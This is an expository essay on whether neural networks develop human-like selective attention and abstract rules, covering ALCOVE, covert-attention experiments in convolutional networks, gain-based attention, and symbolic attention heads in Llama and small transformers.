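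ALCOVE learns which objects go with which category before it shifts much attention. In one of Kruschke's simulations, most objects followed a rule based on a single dimension, but two exceptions near the boundary appeared four times as often as the other objects. ALCOVE classified the exceptions better early in training and the rule-following objects better later, once it had moved attention away from the irrelevant dimension. Nobody had put the rule into the network or changed the training set during training.

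### Filtration and condensation

ALCOVE can stretch its space along the axes but not diagonally. Kruschke regarded this as a strength, because people also find diagonal boundaries harder to learn.

Psychologists study this difference with two kinds of task. In a filtration task, one dimension determines the category and the learner should ignore the other. In a condensation task, the learner has to combine both. For example, one set of stimuli has eight rectangles that vary in height and in the position of a line drawn inside them. Sorting them by height alone is filtration, while sorting them by a diagonal boundary in the space of height and line position is condensation, because a rectangle of medium height can belong to either category, depending on where its line is.

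The stimuli matter as well as the task. The height of a rectangle and the position of its line are separable dimensions, meaning people can easily judge one without the other. The brightness and saturation of a colour patch are integral dimensions, because people mostly see a single overall colour and find it hard to isolate either dimension. People's similarity judgments fit $r = 1$ for separable dimensions and $r = 2$, which is straight-line distance, for integral ones. Straight-line distances stay the same when the axes rotate, so with equal weights an integral pair has no natural axis to attend to. If people learn filtration faster because they can ignore a dimension, the advantage should be greatest with separable stimuli.

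In the early 1990s, the obvious network to test had a single hidden layer and was trained by backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how much each weight contributed to an error. *Human Category Learning* (Kruschke, 1993) compared such a network with ALCOVE on new data from human learners. The plain network did not attend selectively to dimensions as people do, and it learned condensation about as easily as filtration. ALCOVE reproduced the human pattern, in which filtration is easier to learn.

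If each dimension enters the plain network as a number, a hidden unit with weights of 1 and 0 divides the objects along one dimension, and a unit with weights of 1 and 1 divides them diagonally. Training can reach either pair of weights, and the network fails because nothing in it favours the first. In ALCOVE, by contrast, a single attention strength affects every comparison on its dimension. Kruschke noted that a backpropagation network with similar multipliers on its inputs, and fixed weights from the inputs to the hidden units, behaves much like a version of ALCOVE. The multipliers therefore seem to matter more than the way ALCOVE stores examples.

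This result was a problem for the view that networks attend as people do, because it suggested that networks need a built-in form of attention to show the human pattern.

### The reply from deeper networks

Twenty-five years later, Hanson, Caglar and Hanson (2018), in *Attentional Bias in Human Category Learning*, tested deeper networks and more complex stimuli. They first repeated the rectangle test with a network that had one hidden layer of eight units, and it again learned both tasks at the same speed. They then added a second hidden layer of three units. This network learned filtration faster than condensation, as did the 20 students who completed the same tasks.

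The match was only qualitative. The deeper network needed 2,000 training trials, compared with 50 for the shallow one, and both stayed near chance for a long time before they improved, while the students began to improve almost immediately. Hanson and colleagues attribute some of the deeper network's slowness to its small size, which they chose to keep it close to Kruschke's.

For the second test, they generated two computer faces and 20 random variants of each, then picked ten variants of each face at random. In the filtration task, each category contained variants of only one face, while in the condensation task each category mixed variants of both. The networks received images of 50 by 50 pixels. This time even the network with one hidden layer learned filtration faster, so Kruschke's result may partly reflect his simple stimuli and how he coded them.

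Hanson and colleagues conclude that networks can acquire a human-like attentional bias without anyone building it in. The face result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because faces in the same category resembled one another more in the filtration task than in the condensation task. The researchers measured this resemblance in a space derived from people's similarity ratings and found an average correlation of 0.89 for filtration and 0.65 for condensation. A network that relied on overall resemblance would also learn the filtration categories faster, without ignoring any dimension.

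They also compared only filtration with separable stimuli and condensation with integral stimuli, reasoning that the other two combinations fall in between. Without those combinations, the experiment cannot show whether the networks' filtration advantage depends on the type of stimulus, as selective attention predicts. A more direct test would change only the irrelevant dimension after training and check whether the networks' answers stay the same.

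### Abstraction through layers

When Hanson and colleagues plotted the weights of the deeper network, the first layer responded to parts of faces, such as eyes and foreheads, and the third layer's weights resembled a typical face from each category. They think each layer refines the features it receives from the previous layer, which reduces competition between features.

In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), the philosopher Cameron Buckner gives a more general account of this process, which he calls transformational abstraction. The account concerns convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters that each respond to a pattern such as an edge. A pooling step then often keeps only a filter's strongest response in each neighbourhood. If three neighbouring units respond to a vertical edge with 0, 0.9 and 0.1, pooling gives 0.9. If the edge moves slightly and the responses become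 0.9, 0.1 and 0, pooling still gives 0.9, so the network keeps the edge but discards its exact position.

Many layers of filtering and pooling can make a network tolerant of changes in position, size and angle, which Buckner calls nuisance variation. He uses this to address an old puzzle about abstract ideas. John Locke thought that the general idea of a triangle could not be equilateral or scalene, and George Berkeley objected that nobody can imagine a triangle that is neither. In Buckner's account, a network only has to transform many different triangles into similar patterns of activity, so it needs neither such an image nor a definition of a triangle.

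This explains well how a network can become selective without built-in rules about its categories, but it explains attention less well. A pooling step discards the same kind of information whatever the task, whereas a person can ignore an object's position one moment and report it the next. Pooling also builds in its designers' assumption that exact position will rarely matter. Buckner's later book, *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, treats attention as a separate faculty that a network might need in addition to perception.

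### Cueing effects in networks with no attention mechanism

The most detailed evidence that attention-like behaviour can emerge from training concerns attention to locations. It comes from networks that performed versions of the cueing experiments used to study covert attention (attention without eye movements).

Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein trained networks to detect a target in noisy images for their 2024 paper, *Emergent human-like covert attention in feedforward convolutional neural networks*. In the main task, the target was a tilted line on the left or right, and a box marked one side. Half of the images contained the line, and in 80 per cent of those it was inside the box. The networks had no attention heads, no feedback from later to earlier layers and no explicit limit on resources. They learned only from whether their answers were right.

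The networks detected the line more accurately when it was inside the box, as people do. As in human experiments, they also did worse when a target appeared among more distractors, and better when the layout of the distractors had previously predicted the target's location. Srivastava's thesis, *The Emergence of Human-like Covert Visual Attention in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared the networks with 18 people on each task and with a Bayesian ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of the image and the cue. The networks and the ideal observer both showed the human effects, but the networks fitted the human data better.

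Psychologists often explain cueing effects by a limited resource that people direct to the likely location. If that explained the networks' behaviour, smaller networks should depend more on the cue, but Srivastava and colleagues found that network size made no difference. UC Santa Barbara's *New PNAS paper using AI to identify new neuron types* (2025) questions whether such behaviour requires an "attention homunculus", an internal module that decides where to attend. It also points out that bees and archerfish show cueing effects without the brain structures researchers once thought necessary.

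In *Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks*, Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein examined all 180,000 units in each of ten trained networks to find out how the cue influenced the answers. In the early layers, units responded to the box or the line at a particular location. Units that responded to both were most common in the first fully connected layer, where each unit receives input from the whole image.

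Some units were more active for a line inside the box, which is the effect physiologists usually look for. Other units responded in less obvious ways. Cue-inhibitory units became less active when the box appeared. Location-summation units combined evidence from both sides, and location-opponent units were excited by a target and cue on one side but inhibited by them on the other. A Bayesian ideal observer also sums evidence across locations, giving more weight to the cued one, but it has no equivalent of the opponent units.

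The cut-off at zero in each unit's response provided another mechanism. Suppose a line contributes 1 to a unit's input, a similar distractor contributes 0.5, and the unit has a bias of −1. Without the box as a cue, the unit is inactive for both. If the box adds 0.5, the line produces an activation of 0.5 and the distractor still produces 0. The box therefore lets the unit distinguish the line from the distractor, even though no part of the network is dedicated to directing attention.

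*Mechanisms of a Convolutional Neural Network that Learns to Covertly Attend* (Srivastava and Eckstein, 2024) described the cue-inhibitory and location-opponent types as new to physiology. The 2025 study then looked for them in recordings from *Neuronal modulation in the mouse superior colliculus during covert visual selective attention* (Wang, Herman and Krauzlis, 2022), which were made in a midbrain structure while mice performed a cueing task. The 2022 paper attributed the cue's effect on firing rates to stronger activity at the cued location, not to suppression elsewhere. The 2025 study also found cue-inhibitory, location-summation and location-opponent cells. These findings are compatible because an average over many cells can hide some that respond in the opposite way.

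One type of unit in the networks was missing from the mice. It was excited by a target at either location but responded to the cue in opposite ways at the two locations. UC Santa Barbara's *AI helps explain how covert attention works and uncovers new neuron types* suggests that brains may have constraints that the networks lack. The matches are still impressive because nobody had fitted the networks to neural data. They show that the networks can predict cell types, but not that people attend in this way. Chapman and Denison think such learning may best explain neural responses in animals trained extensively on a task.

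### Whether the effect requires selection

A cue can affect accuracy even if a system processes every location equally well. Suppose an ideal observer calculates, for each side of the image, how many times likelier the evidence is if the line is there than if it is not. Since the cue is right 80 per cent of the time, the observer combines the two ratios as

$$0.8\,L_{cued}+0.2\,L_{uncued}$$

and reports a line if the result is above 1. If the ratio is 2 on the left and 0.5 on the right, a box on the left gives 1.6 + 0.1 = 1.7, so the observer reports a line. A box on the right gives 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so it does not. The evidence from each side is exactly the same in both cases. The box changes only how much that evidence counts in the decision.

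This is the most serious problem for the claim that networks select as perceptual attention does, because human attention also seems to change what people perceive. Chapman and Denison recount an experiment in which the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz stared at the centre of a page in a dark room while attending to an area to one side. When he briefly lit the page, he could read letters in the attended area but not most of the others, including some near the centre.

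Modern experiments separate perception from decision with a second cue. The first cue indicates a likely location. After the display appears, a fully reliable second cue shows which location to judge, so the other location should no longer affect the decision. Yet people do better if the first cue directed them to the right place and worse if it did not. Chapman and Denison would not expect a convolutional network to show this effect, and they report that Srivastava and colleagues agree. The network has no bottleneck that forces it to process only part of its input, so it would gain nothing from using the first cue.

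The threshold mechanism lets the cue change how well a unit distinguishes a line from a distractor, so the networks do more than weight evidence at the final stage. But Chapman and Denison attribute most of the improvement to learned associations between cues and targets. Because the line was usually inside the box, units learned to respond to the two together. Those units helped little when the line appeared outside the box.

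They also doubted that such learning could match people's ability to follow an unfamiliar instruction. Skaza, Shehabi and Eckstein (2026) partly answer this doubt in *A Task-Optimized Vision–Language Neural Network Produces Human-Like Linguistic Cueing*. They combined a convolutional network with a language model already trained on text, and gave it verbal cues such as "attend left" or "monitor 3 o'clock". With two possible locations, people's detection rate was 10.2 percentage points higher after correct cues than after incorrect ones, and the network's was 9.8 points higher. For both, direct instructions worked better than indirect ones such as "ignore 3 o'clock".

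In a version with four locations, the difference was 34.7 points for 11 people and 22.3 for ten copies of the network, but the gap between people and networks was not statistically significant. The people behaved as if the cues were right more than 90 per cent of the time, although they were right only 80 per cent of the time. The network came closer to weighting the evidence optimally. It could also use words that had never served as cues in training. "Apex" and "zenith" favoured targets at the top, and "valley" and "floor" favoured targets at the bottom.

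This is more flexible than a learned response to a box, though the flexibility comes largely from the language model, which already represented similar words in similar ways. The design also strengthens the objection. The verbal cue joined the visual information only after the convolutional layers had processed the image, so early visual processing was identical for every cue. Skaza and colleagues still got a cueing effect close to the human one.

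Cueing effects are therefore poor evidence for a selection mechanism. They better support the more modest claim that training for accuracy can make a network use a cue much as people do. A network might likewise learn to weight colour over shape simply because colour is the better predictor.

### Attention as gain

Other researchers build a selection mechanism into the network. In the brain, attending to a feature tends to increase the activity of neurons that respond most strongly to it and reduce the activity of those that respond most strongly to something else, wherever the feature appears in view. Physiologists call this the feature similarity gain model, where gain is a factor that multiplies a unit's response.

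In 2018, Lindsay and Miller, in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*, tested it in VGG-16, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each of its filters produces a feature map, a grid of units that look for the same pattern at different places. They changed the activation of every unit in a map to

$$(1+\beta f)\,\max(0,I)$$

where $I$ is the unit's input, $f$ is how strongly the map prefers the attended category, and $\beta$ is the strength of attention. With $\beta = 0.5$, a map with a preference of 1 has its output multiplied by 1.5, while a map with a preference of −1 has its output halved.

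The network had to detect one of 20 categories in difficult images. Without attention, it was right 64.4 per cent of the time with two overlaid photographs and 55.6 per cent with four in a grid; guessing would give 50 per cent. Attention at the last convolutional layer raised these figures by 18.8 and 22.8 percentage points. Changing the activity without regard to the maps' preferences did not help, so the improvement depended on which maps received the gain. Beyond a certain strength, attention reduced performance because the network began to report the category in images that did not contain it.

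A map's preferred category was an unreliable guide to its influence. Lindsay and Miller calculated how each map's activity would have to change to make the network more likely to report a category, and compared this with the map's preferences. The correlation rose from about 0.2 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones. Increasing the activity of some maps that strongly preferred a category made the network less likely to report it. Morcos and colleagues likewise found that selective units are not necessarily important. In the middle layers, gains based on a map's influence worked better than gains based on its preferences, so the brain might also direct attention partly by what improves performance.

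Gain seems to matter for attention to locations too. *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance* used a network modelled on the visual areas of primates and a task with a different picture in each quarter of the display. As the title indicates, performance improved because of gain, not the accompanying changes in which part of the image each unit responds to.

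*The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Roads and Love, 2020) is the work closest to ALCOVE. The researchers inserted a layer of attention weights after the fourth of VGG-16's five convolutional blocks, with one weight for each of 512 filters. The weights started at 1 and could not become negative. For each goal, such as finding a tabby cat, the researchers trained only these weights. A filter's weight was the same across the whole image, much as an attention strength in ALCOVE applies to a whole dimension.

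They demonstrated the effect with a well-known photograph in which most people cannot see a dalmatian until someone mentions it. The ordinary network's top classification was "shower curtain", with a probability of 5 per cent. With the weights for dalmatians in place, the network assigned "dalmatian" a probability of 55 per cent.

That improvement could have been bias, since a network tuned to detect dalmatians may also report them in images without any. Luo and colleagues therefore trained weights for 200 target classes at five levels of attention. At the lowest level, the target counted no more in training than any other class, and at the highest it was the only class that counted. More attention produced more correct detections and more false alarms. They then calculated the network's sensitivity, which measures how well it distinguishes images with the target from images without it, after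 allowing for how readily it reports the target in general. On ordinary and overlaid photographs, sensitivity peaked when the target counted as much as all 999 other classes together. On photographs chosen because they fool networks, it was highest when the target received almost all the weight in training.

Retraining the network's final layer, the usual way to adapt a network to a new task, could achieve the same goal, but it required 4,096,000 weights per goal instead of 512 and worked less well on all three sets of photographs. Luo and colleagues suggest that the final layer comes too late to change how the network represents an image, whereas a change in the middle can affect every later layer.

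These experiments show that human-like attention weights can improve a network, but not that networks develop such weights by themselves, because the researchers supplied the mechanism. The weights are also less flexible than human attention, since each new goal requires more training.

Another network can remove that limitation by calculating the gains from a description of the task. Luo and colleagues describe a 2018 system by Perez and colleagues as the most similar to their own. In that system, one network processes a question about a picture and produces a multiplier and an added constant for each feature map in a second network, which processes the picture. Questions about colour and shape can therefore change the visual processing differently, without retraining. Unlike gain in the brain, the multipliers can be negative, and Perez and colleagues did not present them as a model of attention.

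With this arrangement, the same green circle can lead to "green" or "circle" depending on the instruction. The gain determines which feature reaches the answer, but the network that processes the instruction sets the gain. If that network has learned only a separate setting for each familiar instruction, it will fail on unfamiliar ones. To handle new instructions reliably, it has to represent what the task requires in a form that applies beyond its training examples, and a weight on colour or shape cannot provide that representation.

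## The case that networks learn abstract rules

Weighting colour or shape does not help when no property of any single item predicts the answer. Suppose a language model receives "iac ilege iac", then "ptest yi ptest", then "ks ixe", and has to supply the next token. The answer is "ks", because the third token in each group repeats the first, a pattern psychologists write as ABA. If the examples followed the ABB pattern, in which the third token repeats the second, the answer would be "ixe".

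The experimenters draw the tokens at random from the model's vocabulary, so the usual associations of "ks" in ordinary text don't help predict what comes next. They also never use a token in more than one group, so the model can't look up what followed "ixe" earlier. The only useful information is which tokens match within each group. In 1999 the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues used patterns of this kind to argue that seven-month-old infants learn rules, and people who think networks learn rules use them for the same reason.

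Marcus later set a standard for such rules, which *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) restates. The operation must be definable without knowing which item currently fills the variable, it must do the same thing to every item, and its output must show which item went with which variable. Marcus concluded that standard multilayer perceptrons, the plain layered networks without attention heads, generally fail to meet this standard.

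### Three kinds of attention head

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how Llama-3.1 70B, an open-weight model, completes these patterns. With two examples in the prompt, the model was right 95 per cent of the time. Yang, Campbell and colleagues propose that it completes the patterns in three stages, each with its own kind of attention head.

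Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, act at the third token of each example. Their queries and keys compare tokens, so most of the attention weight goes to the earlier token that matches. Yang and colleagues think the value vector then passes on only that token's place in the group, whereas in an ordinary head it would pass on something about the token itself. The output at both the second "iac" and the second "ptest" would then amount to "same as the first". They call this output an abstract variable, or symbol, and label it A.

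Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, act at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. They collect the variables from the ends of the two examples and predict that the next variable is also A. Retrieval heads, in the late layers, then find the token that fills role A in the unfinished group and copy it, which gives "ks". This step works only if the model has already bound A to "ks", meaning it has stored the link between them. The variable is then a pointer to content stored somewhere else, which programmers call indirection.

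The attention weights fitted this account. At the third token of an example, symbol abstraction heads attended more to the first token under ABA and more to the second under ABB. At the end of the prompt, symbolic induction heads attended more to the last token of each example, and retrieval heads attended more to the token that the model was about to produce. Yang and colleagues also patched activity from one prompt into another to find out what the heads pass on.

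### Separating a token's role from its identity

They needed prompts in which the same token had different roles. The table shows one set, in which the original prompt is always "iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe" and the right answer to it is "ks".

| Heads tested | Prompt that supplies the activity | Its right answer | Where the patch goes | Predicted answer after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
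| Symbol abstraction | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks | ks | Third token of each example | ixe |
| Symbolic induction | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks | ks | End of the prompt | ixe |
| Retrieval | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ixe ks | ixe | End of the prompt | ixe |

In the first two rows, both prompts have the same right answer and their examples end in the same tokens, so the patch would change nothing if the copied activity represented only tokens. If the activity represented roles, the model would treat the original prompt as ABB and move towards "ixe", which is the right answer to neither prompt. In the third row, both prompts follow ABA, so the patch would change nothing if the activity represented only roles. If it represented the chosen token, the patch would move the model towards "ixe".

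Yang and colleagues measured the effect with a causal mediation score:

$$s=\big(f(c_1^*)[y^*]-f(c_1^*)[y]\big)-\big(f(c_1)[y^*]-f(c_1)[y]\big)$$

Here $c_1$ is the original prompt, $c_1^*$ is the same prompt with the patch, $y$ is the original answer and $y^*$ is the predicted new one. The term $f(c)[y]$ is the logit for $y$, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. Suppose that "ks" has a logit of 12 and "ixe" has 9 before the patch, and 11 and 10 afterwards. The score is (10 − 11) − (9 − 12) = 2, but the model would still answer "ks". A positive score therefore shows that a head shifts the logits toward the predicted answer, but not that it can change the answer by itself. The highest scores for single heads were roughly 0.5 for symbol abstraction and about 1 for the other two types.

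Llama-3.1 70B has 80 layers of 64 attention heads, or 5,120 in all. Yang and colleagues set a score threshold high enough that the probability of even one head passing it by chance was below 5 per cent. Only a small minority of heads passed, and they appeared in the predicted order, from early layers to late ones.

### How abstract the variables are

A head's output should be similar for any two prompts with the same role if it represents roles, and for any two with the same token if it represents tokens. Yang and colleagues built prompts from 40 sets of tokens, measured how similar the outputs were for every pair of prompts, and correlated those similarities with each prediction.

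| Heads | Correlation with the role pattern | Correlation with the token pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The symbol abstraction heads clearly keep some information about the tokens, but a linear probe suggests that a separate part of their activity encodes the role. After training on prompts with one set of tokens, the probe identified the role in prompts with entirely different tokens 98.6 per cent of the time from symbol abstraction heads and 98.1 per cent from symbolic induction heads. The role pattern was also weaker when the model got the answer wrong. For symbolic induction heads, the correlation fell from 0.63 on correct trials to 0.49 on errors.

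Ablation showed that the model depends on these heads. Yang and colleagues disabled heads one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to almost zero for each of the three types. When they disabled the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, or heads chosen at random, they had to remove nearly all 5,120 to lower the probability as much.

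Results were mostly consistent across twelve other models. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were almost perfect with ten examples in the prompt and had all three kinds of head. The GPT-2 models did badly and showed little or no sign of symbol abstraction heads. In Llama-3.1 70B, the same three-stage layout also appeared for analogies between letter strings and between words, but not always with the same heads. Among symbolic induction heads, scores for synonyms and antonyms had a correlation of −0.63, so heads that helped with one relation tended not to help with the other. The model seems to use the same strategy for different tasks without relying on a single set of heads.

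A more modest description of the middle stage is that symbolic induction heads are function vector heads, which output a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) treats the two as the same heads under different names. Their scores correlate strongly (0.86), whereas the correlation is only 0.11 between symbolic induction heads and ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

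The experiment uses only two rules, so it can't distinguish between the two descriptions. A signal that means "the next role is A" and one that means "copy the first token of the group" would occur on the same prompts and have the same effects. Both signals are abstract in that they apply to any tokens. But the second doesn't require a variable A that the model could reuse in other rules, so the evidence that Llama follows a rule is stronger than the evidence that it has symbols.

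### Training networks on the pattern alone

Llama learned from so much text that nobody can say what gave it these heads. Li and Webb therefore trained networks from scratch on only such patterns in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026). (Webb also worked on the Llama study.) Each five-token prompt had one example and an unfinished group. The standard network used the 12-layer design of the smallest GPT-2 model. Three heads in its first layer had the attention patterns, similarities and causal effects of symbol abstraction heads. The GPT-2 design can therefore support such heads, even though the GPT-2 models trained on ordinary text barely have them.

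Their main measure was an intervention that swaps one role for the other. They averaged the activity at the third token over many ABA prompts to get a role vector $\hat e_A$, and over ABB prompts built from the same tokens to get $\hat e_B$. Then, in a new ABA prompt, they changed the activity $z$ at that token in every layer at once:

$$z \leftarrow z-\hat e_A+\hat e_B$$

The tokens in the prompt stay the same, and so does whatever the activity at that position represents about this particular token. If the network's answer changes to exactly what ABB would give, the trial counts as a flip. This is a stricter measure than the causal mediation score, which requires only a shift toward that answer. Li and Webb varied four aspects of the training data and recorded the share of trials that flipped, usually when a network first reached 95 per cent accuracy.

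| What varied | Less diverse training | More diverse training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |
| Number of tokens in the vocabulary | 50: 0%; 100: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | Two: 5% | Ten: 95% |

The first row is the weakest evidence. That experiment's vocabulary had 10,000 tokens, but 200 prompts with four different tokens each can contain at most 800 of them. Networks trained on so few prompts memorised them and failed on new ones, so they had no general solution for the intervention to reveal.

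The second row is more informative, because those networks all did well on new prompts of the familiar kind. When every token is tied to a role, half of them appear only as A and half only as B. A network can then tell an ABA example from an ABB one by recognising its third token as an A-type or a B-type, without comparing it with the other tokens. To test which method the networks used, Li and Webb swapped the two sets of tokens at test time, creating a cue conflict between a token's usual role and what it matches in the prompt. With 100 tokens and complete bias, the networks failed because they had learned facts about individual tokens instead of the relation between them.

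However, the flip rates in that row also come from the swapped prompts, so they are not independent of the failure. On ordinary prompts, the intervention might have flipped answers even in a network that only distinguishes A-type tokens from B-type ones.

Vocabulary size probably matters because it affects how often each example is repeated in training. With 50 tokens there are only 50 × 49 × 2 = 4,900 possible examples, so each one appears about 400 times in 2 million training prompts, and the network could learn them separately. With 10,000 tokens there are about 200 million examples, and most never appear. Having more rules may likewise make it harder to learn examples separately, but the ten rules were also longer (five tokens instead of three), so the last row doesn't isolate the effect of the number of rules.

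### A late change of method

A low flip rate sometimes rose with further training. With 50 tokens, the standard network reached 95 per cent accuracy while its flip rate was still 0. The flip rate then rose sharply, after about 6.5 times as much training as the rise in accuracy had taken. A similar delay occurs in grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and only much later generalises. This network differed in that it was already accurate on new prompts before its method changed.

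This may explain why two results differ so much. In one series, networks with two rules, 100 tokens and no bias had a flip rate of 5 per cent. But the bias experiment, whose training curves come from networks with 100 tokens, starts at 98 per cent. Its networks had 5 million training prompts instead of 2 million, so the flip rates may have been measured at different stages of training.

Size also mattered, and unexpectedly, a much smaller network skipped the first phase. It had two layers and about half a million weights, compared with 86 million in the standard network. It took longer to learn the task, but its flip rate was 96 per cent as soon as it became accurate. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution.

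They say that this first solution relies on first-order statistics, meaning facts about individual tokens, but those can't fully explain it. Without bias, no individual token carries information about the rule, so a network that is right 95 per cent of the time must be combining tokens. It might, for instance, use different units to detect a repeated "tok13" and a repeated "tok49". An average over many tokens would then miss much of the information the network uses, and the intervention would fail. A flip rate of 0 therefore shows that the network has no shared representation of the rule, though it may still detect matches separately for each token.

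### Whether the plain network has symbols

The trained networks reproduced only the first of Llama's three stages. Li and Webb found no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads in them. Instead, the two tokens of the unfinished group occupied separate parts of the activity at the end of the prompt, and the network either rotated these parts or left them unchanged, depending on the rule.

As a simplified example, suppose the activity is two numbers, (2, 5), where 2 stands for the B token, 5 stands for the A token, and the output depends only on the first number. Under ABB, the network leaves the activity unchanged, so the output is the B token. Under ABA, it rotates the activity a quarter turn clockwise to (5, −2), so the output is the A token. Probes supported this account. Li and Webb trained a probe on one rule and tested it on the other. In the first five layers, the probe tracked a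 token's role, and in the last five, it tracked which token was the answer.

This procedure is closer to a switch with two settings, which is all a task with two rules requires, and no part of it follows a pointer to stored content. Li and Webb suspect that a network would need more varied rules, and more uncertainty about which one applies, to develop the other two kinds of head.

They then removed parts of the transformer that looked useful for handling symbols. Networks with separate weights for every position, or with identical queries, keys and values, still had flip rates of 100 per cent. Replacing the dot product with a small learned network lowered the rate only to about 90 per cent. Finally, they removed attention. A multilayer perceptron that received all the tokens at once had a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs, though it needed about 40,000 training steps to master the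 task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer.

Li and Webb conclude that diverse data produces symbolic mechanisms and that no particular design is necessary. One could equally conclude that the flip rate is a poor test for symbols, since the kind of network that Marcus used as the standard example of a system without symbols gets a perfect score.

The second reading looks better supported. A flip shows that the network represents the rule in the same way for many different tokens and that this representation controls the answer, so the network has learned more than a list of memorised cases. But the flip does not show that the network has variables it could rearrange into new rules, and Li and Webb say it is still an open question how the perceptron carries out its solution.

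The test also used only tokens from the training vocabulary. Li and Webb combined them in new ways, but with 10,000 tokens and 5 million prompts, each token had appeared about 2,000 times in training. An abstract rule should cover tokens the network has never seen, yet Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) prove in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* that classical multilayer perceptrons cannot learn such tasks for unseen symbols, however much data they have.

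In the same-different task, a network learns to answer +1 to AA and BB, and −1 to AB and BA, and then has to judge CC and CD. In a plain network, C in the first place and C in the second place are separate inputs with separate weights. Training on A and B never changes the weights for C or D, and nothing links the two Cs, so nothing in the training favors answering +1 to CC over CD. Li and Webb's perceptron links the two Cs by giving a token the same starting vector in every position, so the proof may not apply to it. Testing it on tokens missing from its training data would settle the matter.

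For transformers, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove the opposite, because the dot product can compare two tokens without knowing what they are. For an input $x$ that fits the pattern $z$, the error in the network's output $\hat f(x)$ has, with high probability, this upper limit:

$$|\hat f(x)-f_*(z)|\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+C\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}}$$

Here $f_*(z)$ is the correct label for the pattern, $n$ is the number of training examples, $\delta$ sets the chance that the limit fails, $C$ is a constant, and $\rho$ measures the diversity of the data. If the training examples use $V$ tokens equally often, a given token appears in a "different" pair with probability $2/V$, and $\rho$ is $V/2$. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 makes the second term ten times smaller, but adding examples with the same 100 tokens doesn't change it. The proof covers a very wide transformer with one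 layer of attention, in which only the final weights learn, so it can't predict the numbers for a real model. However, it gives Li and Webb's claim about diversity a mathematical basis and contradicts the idea that design is unimportant.

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) also found a difference between designs. A small transformer learned to apply two operations in a row to six-bit numbers, with one of the 49 pairs of operations left out of its training. On the missing pairs, the transformer scored above 0 every time, while a multilayer perceptron and a method that copies the nearest training example both scored 0.

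Another test of abstraction is whether a rule that a network learned with one set of words helps it with another. An, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this with artificial translation tasks in *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*. Without earlier practice, the language model T5 translated 18.7 per cent of the difficult test sentences correctly. After practice on a task with the same grammar and different words, it translated 71.9 per cent correctly. Practice on a task with a changed grammar left it at 16.0 per cent, so the improvement came from the shared grammar rather than from practice itself. A GPT-2 model went from 8.0 to 47.9 per cent with the shared grammar and stayed at 8.1 with the changed one. Both models also trained on some sentences with the new words before the test, but what they carried over from the earlier practice can't have been facts about the old words.

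How close this comes to symbol processing depends partly on how exact a symbol has to be. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues thought Llama was more likely to approximate their three stages than to implement them precisely. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), which finds symbolic structure in a wide range of models, argues that theories of such networks need symbols, but also that the networks implement symbol systems only approximately. If so, a network's rule could hold for most tokens but fail for some, and high average accuracy would hide the failures.

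### Rules about particular tokens

Some rules in a language model are not abstract. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules automatically from the smallest GPT-2 model. They used sparse autoencoders to split each attention head's input and output into simpler pieces, then searched the head's weights for pairs of input pieces that switch on an output piece. One score measures how strongly the current token draws attention to an earlier one, and another how strongly that earlier token promotes the output.

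Most of the rules are skip-grams, two tokens with a gap between them. For example, one output in the first layer becomes active at "then" if "If" came earlier. Other rules depend on a token being absent. An output that responds to the ends of web addresses becomes weaker if "twitter" has appeared, because "twitter" draws attention away from the token that would have activated it. More than a quarter of the outputs in the first layer had absence rules. A few rules depend on counts, such as one for an output that responds more strongly when "games" occurs several times.

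About 100 skip-grams described most outputs well, though less accurately in later layers. But 100 skip-grams could never express the ABA pattern. A network that can compare tokens can represent the pattern as a single condition, while a list of skip-grams would need a separate entry for each token to specify that it has occurred twice, or 10,000 entries for a vocabulary of 10,000. In this respect, many of the extracted rules resemble the unit that detects green.

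The method could hardly have found an abstract rule in GPT-2, so this result doesn't show that the model lacks them. It describes each rule by one property of the earlier token and one property of the current token. A match between arbitrary tokens depends on many such pairs at once, and Friedman and colleagues say their rules leave out interactions of this kind. They also found the later layers harder to describe, so the two kinds of rule could easily exist in the same model.

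### From completing a sequence to choosing a label

Classification is easier than sequence completion in that a classifier only has to choose a familiar label, such as "dax", while a network completing ABA has to produce the repeated token itself. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that large transformers fail to copy a token that was absent from training without a small change to their design. The positive result for transformers applies to tasks with familiar labels, so in theory they can learn "dax if the two items match" and apply it to items that were not in training.

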